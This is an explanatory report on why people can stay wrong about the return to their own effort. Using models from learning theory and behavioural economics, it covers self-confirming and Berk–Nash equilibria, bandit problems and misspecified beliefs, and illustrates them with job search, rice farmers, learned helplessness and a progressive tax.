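# Wrong beliefs about the return to one's own effort, and why feedback can fail to correct them

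## What does it mean to be wrong about the return to one's own effort?

The return to effort is how much more a person produces with one more unit of effort, before subtracting what the person gives up to make that effort. A student who studies another hour for an exam and a job seeker who sends another application both act on some belief about this quantity, even if neither could put a number on it. Economists are interested in errors in this belief because experience does not reliably correct them. People normally see only the result of the effort they made, not what a different effort would have produced, so they can collect feedback for years and still be wrong about what trying harder would bring.

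Research on the problem draws on learning theory, which studies how beliefs change with evidence and where they end up, and behavioural economics, which studies how people's beliefs and choices differ from those of an ideally rational agent.

### The choice of effort

A small model fixes the terms. Let e stand for effort, A for ability (a fixed personal trait that raises output) and Φ for the return to effort. In every period the person produces

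output = (A + e)Φ + noise,

where the noise is luck, good or bad, and averages zero. Effort has a cost, c(e) = e²/2, which rises faster as effort rises: the first unit costs 0.5 and the second another 1.5. The payoff is output minus this cost.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) applies this output formula, with a more general cost, to an employee or student who periodically sees grades, promotions or other rewards but does not know the return to effort. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) uses the same example, with a for effort e, α* for ability A and θ* for the return Φ.

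The person's best effort is e = Φ. A small increase in effort adds Φ to output per unit of effort and, with this cost function, adds e to the cost per unit, so more effort raises the payoff as long as e is below Φ. If A = 1 and Φ = 1, the best effort is 1, which gives an average output of 2 and a payoff of 1.5.

But people act on what they believe. If ã is their believed ability and φ is the believed return, they expect an average output of (ã + e)φ and, by the same reasoning, choose e = φ. Their choice of effort therefore does not depend on their believed ability.

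### Level and slope

In the model, the graph of expected output against effort is a straight line, and a person can be wrong about its height or its steepness. Someone who believes ã = 2 and φ = 1 is wrong about the height. This person chooses the optimal effort, e = 1, but expects an output of 3 and gets 2 on average. Someone who believes φ = 0.5 is wrong about the steepness, so they choose half the optimal effort and get a payoff of 1.375 instead of the possible 1.5.

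The error can also lead to too much effort. A person who believes φ = 1.5 works at e = 1.5 and produces 2.5 on average, but the effort costs 1.125, so the payoff is again 1.375. With this cost function, the loss is (Φ − φ)²/2 whether the person overestimates or underestimates the return. An observer who looked only at output would think the overworked person was the most successful of the three.

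In *Unemployed but Optimistic*, a study of unemployment insurance, Spinnewijn (2014) distinguishes two beliefs that job seekers hold. The "baseline" belief concerns the level, or what they think their chance of finding work is at a given search effort. The "control" belief concerns the slope, or how much they think searching harder would raise that chance. The control belief governs how hard they search. Errors in the baseline belief also do harm, because a job seeker who wrongly expects to find work soon saves too little for a long spell without it. If the true relation between effort and the chance of finding work is a curve, the relevant slope is the one at the effort the person has chosen.

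The two errors can point in the same direction or in opposite directions, and Spinnewijn constructs a case of each. In the first, ability multiplies the effect of searching, so people who overrate their ability overrate both their chances and how much searching improves them. In the second, searching removes a fixed share of the risk of staying unemployed. Suppose the risk is 80% without any search, and diligent searching halves it to 40%, a reduction of 40 percentage points. A job seeker who believes the risk without search is only 40% expects diligent searching to lower it to 20%, a reduction of only 20 points. This person is too optimistic about the outcome at every level of effort and therefore underestimates the return to effort.

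### Low effort with correct beliefs

Low effort does not by itself prove that a person is wrong about the return. A person who values free time highly may have a cost of effort of e², twice the ordinary e²/2. If this person correctly believes that the return is 1, their best effort is 0.5. A person with the ordinary cost who wrongly believes that the return is 0.5 would choose the same effort. Better information would change only the second person's effort. Laziness, in the sense of not doing what one judges worth doing, is also different from a wrong belief, since a lazy person may know the return.

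Behaviour alone cannot separate these cases, because the same choices fit many combinations of tastes and expectations. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. He considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations about refusal. Four of the six offer an even split, two because they care about the other player's share as well as their own, and two only to maximise what they can expect to keep. Manski found a similar problem, closer to the question of effort, in a simple model of schooling. A researcher who misjudges how young people form expectations can conclude that they do not care about the returns to schooling, when they do care but forecast those returns differently than the researcher assumed.

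Surveys mostly ask job seekers how likely they are to find work within some period, as Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022) point out in *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search*. The answers give beliefs about the level rather than the slope. They also partly reflect how hard people already search, and some job seekers search hard because they are hopeful. A survey of people on unemployment benefits in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010 came closer to measuring the slope by asking how many weeks they thought it would take to find work, and then how many it would take if they searched for an extra hour every day. Without a question like the second, proof that people are too optimistic about their prospects does little to show whether they overrate or underrate the return to their effort.

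### One average for two unknowns

Given time, bad luck is easier to rule out than a taste for leisure, because a person who keeps track of their results will eventually know almost exactly what their current level of effort yields. Suppose A = 1, Φ = 1 and e = 1, so the expected result is 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single result may be far from 2, but the average of a hundred results will usually be within 0.2 of it, and the average of ten thousand within 0.02.

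But the average is one number, and the person has two things to learn from it. Every pair of beliefs for which (ã + 1)φ = 2 accounts for it perfectly. Three such pairs, the true one first, make very different recommendations:

| Believed ability ã | Believed return φ | Average output predicted at e = 1 | Average output predicted at e = 2 | Effort that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
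| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A person who thinks "I am very able, and effort adds little" and a person who thinks "I am not very able, and effort adds a lot" can both find support in the same record. More results at e = 1 make the estimate of 2 more precise, but they don't help us choose between the rows.

Working for a while at a different effort level would distinguish the three pairs, because they imply different averages at e = 2. Two effort levels also give two equations, which is enough to solve for the two unknowns. The true average at e = 2 is 3, so the extra unit of effort added 1. This is Φ, and ability then follows from the original average.

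The ambiguity can lead the person to choose the wrong effort only because ability and the return enter the formula differently. If output were (A + Φ)e instead, the results at e = 1 would again reveal only a sum, A + Φ = 2, and the person might be badly wrong about how it divides. But an extra unit of effort would add that sum to output, so the person would choose the same effort under every pair of values that fits the results. Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that people who are overconfident about their ability still end up choosing the best action if ability and the other unknown affect output only through some joint quantity, such as the total ability of a team.

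Outsiders who judge a worker by results face a similar ambiguity, except that they do not see the effort. In the model of *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), workers know how productive their effort is, while society has to infer it. When society underrates a worker's ability, it attributes better-than-expected results to effort, so a stereotype about who is able leads to a second one about who works hard.

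### When evidence leads to the truth

In the standard account, a rational person learns by Bayesian updating. The person starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, which together make up the prior. After every result, the person multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that result if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. This raises the probability of hypotheses under which the result was likely, relative to those under which it was unlikely.

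Suppose a new salesperson thinks the return to effort in the job is equally likely to be high or low. At the effort this person makes, a pitch succeeds two times in three if the return is high and one time in three if it is low. Each success therefore doubles the odds that the return is high, and each failure halves them. After three successes and one failure, the odds are four to one, a probability of 80%. The odds depend only on how far successes outnumber failures. If the return is high, that lead grows by one every three pitches on average, so after thirty pitches it will typically be about ten, and the odds about a thousand to one. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves for a two-hypothesis case of this form that belief converges on the truth with probability one, whichever hypothesis is true, from any starting belief that gives both a positive probability.

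The mathematician Joseph Doob generalised the result in 1949. As Miller (2018) explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, if the truth is drawn from a person's prior, then with probability one their beliefs will concentrate ever more closely around it. For someone learning about effort, this means that the truth must be among the hypotheses they take seriously, and the data must be able to distinguish it from the others.

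The first requirement is stricter than it looks. Doob's guarantee covers only true values within "a set of prior mass one" (*Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, 2025), and that mass is calculated from the person's own prior. Liang gives the extreme case of someone who is certain from the outset that an unknown number is zero. No evidence will change this person's mind, yet the theorem holds, because the values it fails to cover are ones to which the person gave no probability.

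### Missing data and excluded truths

Both requirements can fail in the choice of effort. In the first case, an open-minded person gives some probability to every row of the table above, but their employer fixes effort at e = 1. All the rows predict the same results at that level, so updating never changes their relative odds, however many results the person sees. The person lacks data from another effort level.

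People who are free to choose their effort do not necessarily see evidence that would correct a wrong belief. Someone who leans towards ã = 2.5 and φ = 0.5 will choose effort e = 0.5 and expect an average output of 1.5. The true values also give an average of 1.5 at that effort, so the person sees nothing that contradicts the belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which a person makes the best choice given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about what the person observes but may be wrong about choices the person never tries.

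A person may instead be certain that ã = 3, when in fact A = 1, and be uncertain only about the return. The true pair is then not among the person's hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo call a model correctly specified if the process that generates the data is one of those the person considers, and misspecified if it is not. In a misspecified model, updating works as usual but leads to a belief other than the truth. They illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who believes that its chance of landing heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. After many tosses, the observer becomes certain that it is 0.6, the value on the list that fits best. A Berk–Nash equilibrium occurs when a person's effort is best given a belief of this kind, and the belief is the best available fit to the results of that effort.

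Trying a different effort level corrects the open-minded person but not the person who is sure that ã = 3. The open-minded person needs only one long enough spell at e = 2 to see an average of 3 and discard the false rows. The other person sees the same average, divides it by a supposed ability plus effort of 5, and concludes that the return is 0.6, whereas at e = 1 the same reasoning gave 0.5. This person will not arrive at the true return of 1 at any effort level, because they always divide by too large a number.

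## Can someone with a sound model still give up too early?

An open-minded person can correct a false belief about the return to effort by working at a different level for long enough. But a trial requires some sacrifice, and people use the belief that may be wrong to decide whether to make it. Someone who thinks that hard work brings little has little reason to work hard, and so never gets the results that would show otherwise. This can happen even to someone who reasons correctly and counts the true return among the possibilities.

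### Beliefs that no result contradicts

Such a person is in the self-confirming equilibrium described in the previous section. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defined the concept for games, where the beliefs are about how the other players will act. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, is stricter because it also requires correct beliefs about situations that never arise.

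When one person is choosing effort, the unknown process that turns effort into output takes the place of the other players. Every hypothesis the person still considers possible must then imply the same distribution of results at the chosen effort as the true process does.

Fudenberg and Levine later separated the losses people know they are taking from those that only a trial could reveal (*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, 2009). In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects a low offer knows how much money is lost, but a proposer who offers more than the other player would have required does not. Fudenberg and Levine estimate that proposers' unknowing losses are three to five times the knowing losses of players who reject offers. That probably overstates the role of ignorance, since an even offer can also come from generosity, as in Manski's example.

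### An early failure

Economists model the decision to try something uncertain as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler chooses among several arms with unknown payoffs, and each pull earns money and gives information about that arm only. Rothschild (1974), in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, applied the idea to a shop that does not know how likely customers are to buy at each price. Even a shop that plans optimally for the whole future may settle permanently on the less profitable price, and two shops with identical customers may settle on different prices.

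The same can happen with effort. Suppose low effort returns 1 for certain, while high effort returns 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, with the burden of effort already subtracted. The true chance of success is 0.6, so high effort returns 1.8 on average. The person believes the chance is either 0.6 or 0.2, and starts 45% sure that it is 0.6. They choose myopically, taking the option with the higher expected return now and ignoring what they could learn from a trial.

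At the start, the expected chance of success is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.38. High effort therefore has an expected payoff of 1.14, and the person tries it. If the first attempt fails, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the true hypothesis to 29%:

(0.45 × 0.4) / (0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.62 ≈ 0.29.

The expected payoff of high effort is now 0.95, less than the certain 1 from low effort. The person switches to low effort, which yields 1 under both hypotheses, so the belief stays at 29% and the person never tries high effort again. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and the person reached it without updating incorrectly.

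This outcome is not rare. To find its probability, let L be the probability the person assigns to the rival hypothesis divided by the probability they assign to the true one. L starts at 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A success divides L by three, because success is three times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the rival, and a failure doubles it. The person stops when their belief in the true hypothesis falls below one third, which happens when L rises above 2.

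Since high effort really succeeds 60% of the time, the average value of L after the next trial is

0.6 × L/3 + 0.4 × 2L = 0.2L + 0.8L = L.

L is a martingale, meaning that its average next value equals its present value. It is also bounded, because it is below 2 before the final failure and so below 4 after it. The average final value of a bounded martingale equals its starting value. L ends between 2 and 4 if the person stops, and goes to zero as successes accumulate if the person never stops. The starting value of L therefore equals the chance of stopping multiplied by the average L at the moment of stopping.

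The first trial fails 40% of the time, and when it does, the person stops at once. In the other 60% of cases, L falls to 0.41, so the chance of stopping later is between 0.41/4 and 0.41/2, or roughly 10% to 20%. Adding 60% of these figures to the initial 40% gives a total chance of stopping between 46% and 52%. About half of people in this position permanently give up an effort that would have given them 80% more.

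### Why patience does not remove the problem

A person who cares about the future has a reason to continue after the first failure, because a success would make high effort worthwhile in every later period. This takes little patience in this example, where someone with a belief of 29% should try again if they value the next period's payoff at 40% or more of the present one.

Patience makes wrongly giving up less likely, but even a patient person will stop after enough failures. Suppose someone values each period at 90% of the one before, so a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 9 today. After a run of failures, their belief in the true hypothesis has fallen to 4%. One more trial has an expected payoff of 0.65, which is 0.35 less than low effort would give. At best, the trial would reveal the truth immediately, giving a 4% chance of gaining 0.8 in every later period. That chance is worth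 0.04 × 0.8 × 9 = 0.29, less than the 0.35 loss. This person rationally stops once their belief falls to a threshold somewhere between about 5% and 18%, so by the martingale argument, their chance of wrongly giving up is between 3% and 27%.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied this kind of incomplete learning in a general setting. A Bayesian cannot expect their own belief to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed it. The probability they give to any hypothesis is therefore a martingale from their own point of view, and because it stays between zero and one, it eventually settles. But it may settle before they have learned the truth. The theory guarantees only that, once learning has ended, the person's action is the best one under the final belief and produces no results that would change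 that belief.

### Why pessimism lasts longer than optimism

Now suppose the true chance of success is 0.2, so high effort yields only 0.6. Even someone who starts 95% sure that the chance is 0.6 will give up after about a dozen trials on average, losing about 5 in total. If the true chance is instead 0.6, someone who starts only 30% sure of that expects 0.96 from high effort, so they never try it and lose 0.8 every period indefinitely. False optimism is more likely to be corrected because it leads people to try high effort and see how often it succeeds.

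Fudenberg and Levine compared the two errors by simulation. The familiar action always paid 0, and the new action paid either 1 or −1 with unknown probabilities. They ran each case 10,000 times and measured the share of time the person spent on the better action, giving earlier periods more weight. A discount factor of 0.5 means the person values each period half as much as the one before.

| Initial error | Average payoff expected from the new action | True average payoff | Time on the better action, discount factor 0.5 | Time on the better action, discount factor 0.9 |
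|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pessimism | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 51% |
| False pessimism | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| False optimism | 0.2 | −0.2 | 10% | 39% |
| False optimism | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6% | 48% |

Pessimists usually learn quickly or not at all, while optimists learn gradually but reliably. The impatient pessimists never tried the new action, but when its average payoff was 0.9, patient people with the same mild pessimism spent 97% of their time on it. Patient mild pessimists did better than the mild optimists, because testing the new action also meant using the better one.

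Something similar happens to learners who follow much simpler rules than Bayes' rule. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Learners who repeat what has worked and avoid what has not will correct an impression that is too good, because they keep trying the option, but not one that is too bad, because they stop. Over time, this biases them against risky options, which have more bad early results by chance, and against new ones, which often go badly until the learner has had practice. From outside, the learner appears to dislike risk or change. A student whose marks don't improve in the first weeks of serious study, whether from bad luck or lack of practice, could drop the habit in this way.

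Denrell and March find that slower adaptation, less precise choice and poorer memory all weaken the bias, but also make people stay longer with options that really are bad. In the effort example, if the myopic person commits to ten trials before judging, the chance of wrongly giving up falls from about half to between 9% and 13%. But if the true chance of success is 0.2, the person loses 4 on average over those ten trials.

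### Small changes in effort

Outside such models, effort is never perfectly constant. People have busy weeks and slack ones, and the differences provide some evidence about the return even when nobody is experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine raise this objection to an earlier theory of prices by Hahn, in which firms wrongly believe that any price change would reduce their profits. They doubt that such a belief could last, because prices vary a little all the time and firms get a lot of feedback.

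How far the objection applies to effort depends on how much effort varies and how noisy the results are. In the linear model of the previous section, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the person wants to distinguish a return of 1 from a return of 0.5. If they compare efforts of 1 and 2, they need about 32 results at each level for the two predictions to differ by two standard errors. If they compare efforts of 1 and 1.2, they need about 800 at each level. A salesperson who makes several pitches a day might collect that many, but a student who sits two exams a year will not.

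Small changes can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of two countries that both grant monopolies to a foreign investor. If one of them stops, the investor moves everything to the other, and stopping looks like a disaster. If both stopped, the investor would stay and total welfare would rise. Effort can work this way when it brings results only beyond a threshold. A student far below the pass mark who studies slightly more will still fail, and may conclude that studying is useless.

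### When low effort makes results less informative

In the cases so far, the person has stopped learning entirely. In *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024), people keep learning, but how fast they learn depends on how hard they work. Output is ability A times effort e, plus noise, so A is the return to effort. People estimate A by dividing output by effort. If the noise does not depend on effort, this estimate is noisier when effort is low.

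Suppose the true A is 1, the noise has a variance of 1 and effort e reduces utility by e²/2, so that people set effort equal to the ability they believe they have. One person believes 0.5 and another 1.5. One result gives an estimate of A with a variance of 1/e², which is 4 for the underconfident person and 0.44 for the overconfident one, so the overconfident person gets nine times as much information from it. If both hold their initial beliefs with a variance of 1, then under Bayes' rule the underconfident person closes 20% of the gap to the truth on average, moving to 0.6, and the overconfident person closes 69%, moving to 1.15. The average of their beliefs falls from 1 to 0.88, so the pair is now underconfident on average.

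Lemoine proves that the direction of the bias depends on how the noise changes with effort. If the variance of the noise rises more slowly than the square of effort, hard work makes results more informative, and people become underconfident on average. If it rises faster, hard work makes results less informative, so people correct overconfidence more slowly and become overconfident on average. Both results assume that people start with beliefs close to their own true ability. The direction can reverse for a time if everyone starts with the same belief and abilities differ more widely than that belief allows for. The most able people then start out too pessimistic, and when hard work makes results more informative, their early successes lead them to work harder and learn faster.

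The bias disappears only in the limit of infinite data. In Lemoine's simulation of a million people, with noise that did not depend on effort, average underconfidence peaked in the fourth period. It was 78% of its maximum in the tenth period and 12% in the hundredth. These results leave out the possibility that effort falls to zero, at which point outcomes contain no information about ability and learning stops. Lemoine also describes a bandit model by Deimen and Wirtz in which students who see no successes may stop working hard and remain underconfident.

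A manager who understands this process could use it to get more effort from employees without lying to them. In Lemoine's example, the manager gives detailed feedback after low effort and vaguer feedback after high effort. Employees who are too pessimistic then correct their beliefs faster than those who are too optimistic. Employees as a whole become overconfident on average and work harder, even if they know about the policy.

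### Rice farmers and new seed

*Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap* (Tyack, Arouna and colleagues, 2025) provides field evidence that underconfident people make fewer trials. The study covered 1,957 rice farmers in 98 villages in northern Côte d'Ivoire and southern Mali, where drought threatens the yields of existing varieties. Each farmer answered seven questions about farming and then guessed how many answers were right. The study classed the 35% who guessed too low as underconfident and the 42% who guessed too high as overconfident.

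The farmers could then bid for a kit with 25 grams of drought-tolerant seed and the equipment to grow it on a small plot beside their own variety. Each named the most they would pay, up to 1,600 CFA francs, and a dice roll set the price. A farmer whose bid was high enough paid that price rather than the bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the kit was worth to them. The average bid was 907 francs, and the kit cost about 800 to supply.

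Bids fell by about 24 francs for each point of underconfidence, while overconfidence made no clear difference. Farmers who underrated their score by two or more points bid 96 francs, or about 10%, less than those who guessed their score to within a point. Tyack and colleagues calculate that if the kits were sold at cost, about 10% fewer underconfident farmers would buy one. Attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to confidence, so they did not explain the gap.

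These data, however, show the trap itself less clearly. The researchers measured confidence rather than changing it, so some other difference between farmers could explain the bids. Each farmer also bid only once, so the study cannot show whether those who went without the seed stayed underconfident as a result. When the researchers entered guessed and actual scores as separate variables, neither clearly predicted bids. The estimated effect of the actual score was positive, whereas underconfidence alone would make it negative. When asked hypothetical questions, underconfident farmers were somewhat less willing to try such seed on a tenth of their land, but no less willing to try it on half or all of it.

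The study fits the prediction that people who doubt themselves pay less for a chance to learn. But it measures doubt about farming knowledge, which is only loosely related to beliefs about what more effort would bring. A later section covers other ways a fixed wrong belief about ability can distort the estimated return.

### Families and governments

The same mechanism can sustain disagreement across generations. In Piketty's (1995) *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics*, families do not know how much income depends on effort and how much on social origins and luck. They learn from their own history and pass their beliefs on to their children. Although all families have the same preferences and update rationally, they can disagree permanently about the effect of effort on income.

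Suppose the chance of a high income is 0.2 + 0.5e, a high income is worth 1 more than a low one, and effort e again lowers the payoff by e²/2. A family that knows this chooses e = 0.5 and reaches a high income 45% of the time. Another family believes the chance is 0.26 + 0.2e, so it chooses e = 0.2 and expects a high income 30% of the time. The true chance at that effort is also 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the family sees no sign of an error in its own records. It can learn little from other families' incomes because it cannot see how hard they worked, and testing its belief would mean risking a generation's careers.

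In Piketty's model, families who think effort makes little difference work less. They also favour more redistribution, because they don't expect taxes to discourage much useful work. Families who think effort makes a big difference work more and favour less redistribution.

Fudenberg and Levine describe a related case in which the government holds the false belief, using a simplified version of a model by Alesina and Angeletos. Under low redistribution, people would invest, and both they and the government would get a payoff of 2. Under high redistribution, people have no reason to invest. They get 1, and the government gets 1.5 because it also values fairness at 0.5. If the government believes that nobody would invest even under low redistribution, it expects to get only 1 from lowering redistribution, so it keeps redistribution high. Income then depends mostly on luck, as the government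 believes, but only because its policy has removed the reward for investing. Cautious tax cuts could reveal the error, but their effects are slow and hard to separate from other changes in the economy.

### Learned helplessness

The best-known example of giving up comes from experiments on dogs. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, gave electric shocks to two groups of eight dogs in harnesses. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other group received shocks of the same length but could not end them, and a third group received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put all the dogs in a box where they could escape shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to end the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Only one of the dogs with no earlier shocks failed that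 often, and none of the dogs that had been able to end the shocks did.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs without control had learned that nothing they did made a difference. In this report's terms, the dogs had correctly learned that the return to effort was zero in the harness, carried that belief over to the box, and then tried too little to discover that the return was now positive. Seligman, Maier and Geer found in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968) that helpless dogs began to escape by themselves after the experimenters had repeatedly dragged them over the barrier, as one would expect if the dogs had lacked data.

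Other findings fitted less well with the idea that the dogs had come to believe effort was useless. Some helpless dogs jumped the barrier and escaped, yet went back to enduring the shocks on later trials, although a single success should be strong evidence that jumping works. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, also found that the passivity after one session of shocks had largely gone within two days, whereas a belief should not fade without new evidence.

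Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. Drawing mainly on research with rats, they concluded that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock. It comes from activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control. They detect this control through the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which then suppresses the passive response. When researchers switched off part of this region during shocks that rats could stop, the rats later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated it during shocks that rats could not stop, the rats later escaped normally.

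The 1967 dog experiments are therefore no longer good evidence that animals give up because experience has taught them that effort is useless, since the dogs' passivity did not require any belief about the return to effort. Missing data still have a role in the revised theory, because an animal that does not act cannot discover that acting works, and experience of control protects animals against later passivity. But in this theory, learning explains why some animals keep trying, not why others stop. The experiments also studied the aftermath of severe shocks, so they do not settle what happens when a student fails an exam or a job seeker is rejected. Showing that a self-confirming belief is at work in those cases requires evidence about what people expect from effort and whether they change their minds when they see its results.

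## How can a wrong model be confirmed by its own results?

The people in the previous section stayed wrong because they stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected them, but someone with a misspecified model can stay wrong while collecting plenty of evidence. Every hypothesis they consider is false, so new results can only move them from one false hypothesis to another. Their belief usually still settles, and they may then choose a level of effort whose results sustain that belief.

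### Where belief settles when the truth is missing

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out which hypothesis an observer comes to favour when all of them are false. The observer in the earlier example tosses a fair coin but believes its chance of landing heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis θ by θ for every head and by 1 − θ for every tail, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the total factor before rescaling is [θ(1 − θ)]⁵⁰, which is largest for 0.6. An observer who started with equal probabilities now favours 0.6 over 0.3, the next most probable hypothesis, by about 800 to one. Another hundred tosses with the same split would raise the odds to about 630,000 to one.

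The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data that the truth produces. For each possible result, we divide its true probability by its probability under the hypothesis and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often each result really occurs. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p, it is

p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

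This is zero if θ = p and positive otherwise.

| Hypothesis θ | Divergence from a fair coin | Odds in favour of 0.6 after 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 800 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

Berk's theorem applies to independent observations from an unchanging source. With probability one, belief concentrates on the hypothesis with the least divergence, or on several if they tie. The probability assigned to the other hypotheses shrinks exponentially as observations accumulate.

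Belief settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, which is not always the one with the nearest number. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the observer considers only 0.8 and 0.99. The second is slightly nearer to 0.9, but it implies that tails come up once in a hundred tosses instead of once in ten. Its divergence is 0.144, against 0.037 for 0.8, so the observer comes to believe 0.8. In the linear model of effort, where the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared gap between the predicted and the true average output.

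If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, belief may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo describe an observer of a fair coin who considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend on how far heads outnumber tails. For a fair coin, that lead drifts up and down without limit. The observer is 99.6% sure of 0.75 when heads lead by five and just as sure of 0.25 when tails lead by five, and keeps swinging between the two indefinitely.

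The previous section's martingale argument that a Bayesian's belief must eventually settle holds only when the data behave as the believer expects. It doesn't apply here, because the coin is fair and the observer expects it to favour one side.

### When the person's choices produce the data

Berk's observer has no influence on the coin. A worker's effort, however, affects the results the worker sees, and a hypothesis that fits best at one effort may fit badly at another. We therefore cannot find the belief first and the effort afterwards. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, find both together. For one person, the procedure is:

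1. Suppose that the person always makes a certain effort, or divides their time between several levels in fixed proportions.
2. For each hypothesis in the person's model, compute the divergence between the results it predicts at that effort and the results that really occur. With several levels of effort, weight each by its share of the time.
3. Keep the hypothesis with the least divergence, or all of them if several tie.
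4. Find the best effort for someone who believes what is left.
5. If this is the effort supposed at the start, it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the person divides their time, every level they use must be best under the same belief.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium always exists when people have a finite number of choices and may divide their time between them.

In one of their examples, based on a story told by Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The performances are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the comments have no effect. But the instructor believes that each performance equals the previous one plus an effect of the comment.

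An instructor who criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest will see criticised students improve by 0.8 on average and praised students get worse by 0.8. Both changes are regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise harms, and starts to criticise good performances too, limited only by a dislike of making unfair comments. If that dislike is equal to twice the distance between the performance and the average, in equilibrium the instructor criticises every performance below 0.88, or 81% of them. At that threshold, students seem to gain 0.33 from criticism and lose 1.43 from praise, which makes the threshold look right to the instructor.

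The instructor expects a good performance to follow a good one and a bad one to follow a bad one, but the performances the instructor watches every day don't follow this pattern. This error could not occur in a self-confirming equilibrium, where the divergence at the chosen action is zero. It can occur in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where the divergence only has to be the smallest that the person's model allows.

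If the person's model includes the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, because the true hypothesis has a divergence of zero and so does any hypothesis that fits equally well. A self-confirming equilibrium may not be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it may rest on a belief about untried actions that the person's model rules out. If the model includes the truth and the results at the chosen action leave only one possible prediction for every other action, the person's beliefs are correct and the choice is the best one.

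### A worker who misreads a progressive tax

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is directly about effort. Suppose a worker's income z equals their effort, which costs them z²/2, and they pay 0.2z² in tax. The tax is progressive, with an average rate (the share of income paid in tax) of 0.2z and a marginal rate (the tax on one more unit of income) of 0.4z. The worker does best when the take-home pay from one more unit of effort equals its cost, so 1 − 0.4z = z, and the best income is about 0.714.

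But the worker thinks the tax is proportional, with one rate for all income. The worker estimates the rate by dividing the bill by income, then chooses an income equal to one minus that rate. Someone who starts at an income of 0.5 gets a bill of 0.05, infers a rate of 10% and raises their income to 0.9. The next bill implies a rate of 18%, so the worker cuts back to 0.82, then moves to 0.836 and then to 0.833, and stays there. The bill is now 0.139, or 16.7% of income, as the worker expected.

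But the marginal rate at this income is 33.3%. If we count take-home pay as output, the worker believes the return to effort is 0.833 when it is 0.667, and so works too hard. The worker's payoff after tax and effort is 0.347, about 3% less than the possible 0.357. The tax authority gains more than the worker loses, since it collects 0.139 instead of 0.102.

The same misreading lowers effort when each extra unit of effort earns more than the last. Suppose a salesperson earns 0.5e + 0.2e² in commission at effort e. The best effort is 0.833, but a salesperson who mistakes the average commission per unit of effort for the return to extra effort settles at 0.625. The average commission at that level is 0.625 per unit, which matches the salesperson's expectation, but a little more effort would earn 0.75 per unit.

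Because nothing in this version of the tax example is random, the worker's belief predicts every bill perfectly at the chosen income, so the equilibrium is also self-confirming. When income varies, the misspecification shows up in the tax bills. Suppose luck adds 0.2 to income in half of all years and subtracts 0.2 in the other half. A worker who aims for 0.833 then pays 20.7% of income in good years and 12.7% in bad ones. A worker who believes the tax is proportional attributes the difference to random changes in the rate, uses the average of 16.7%, and keeps working too hard.

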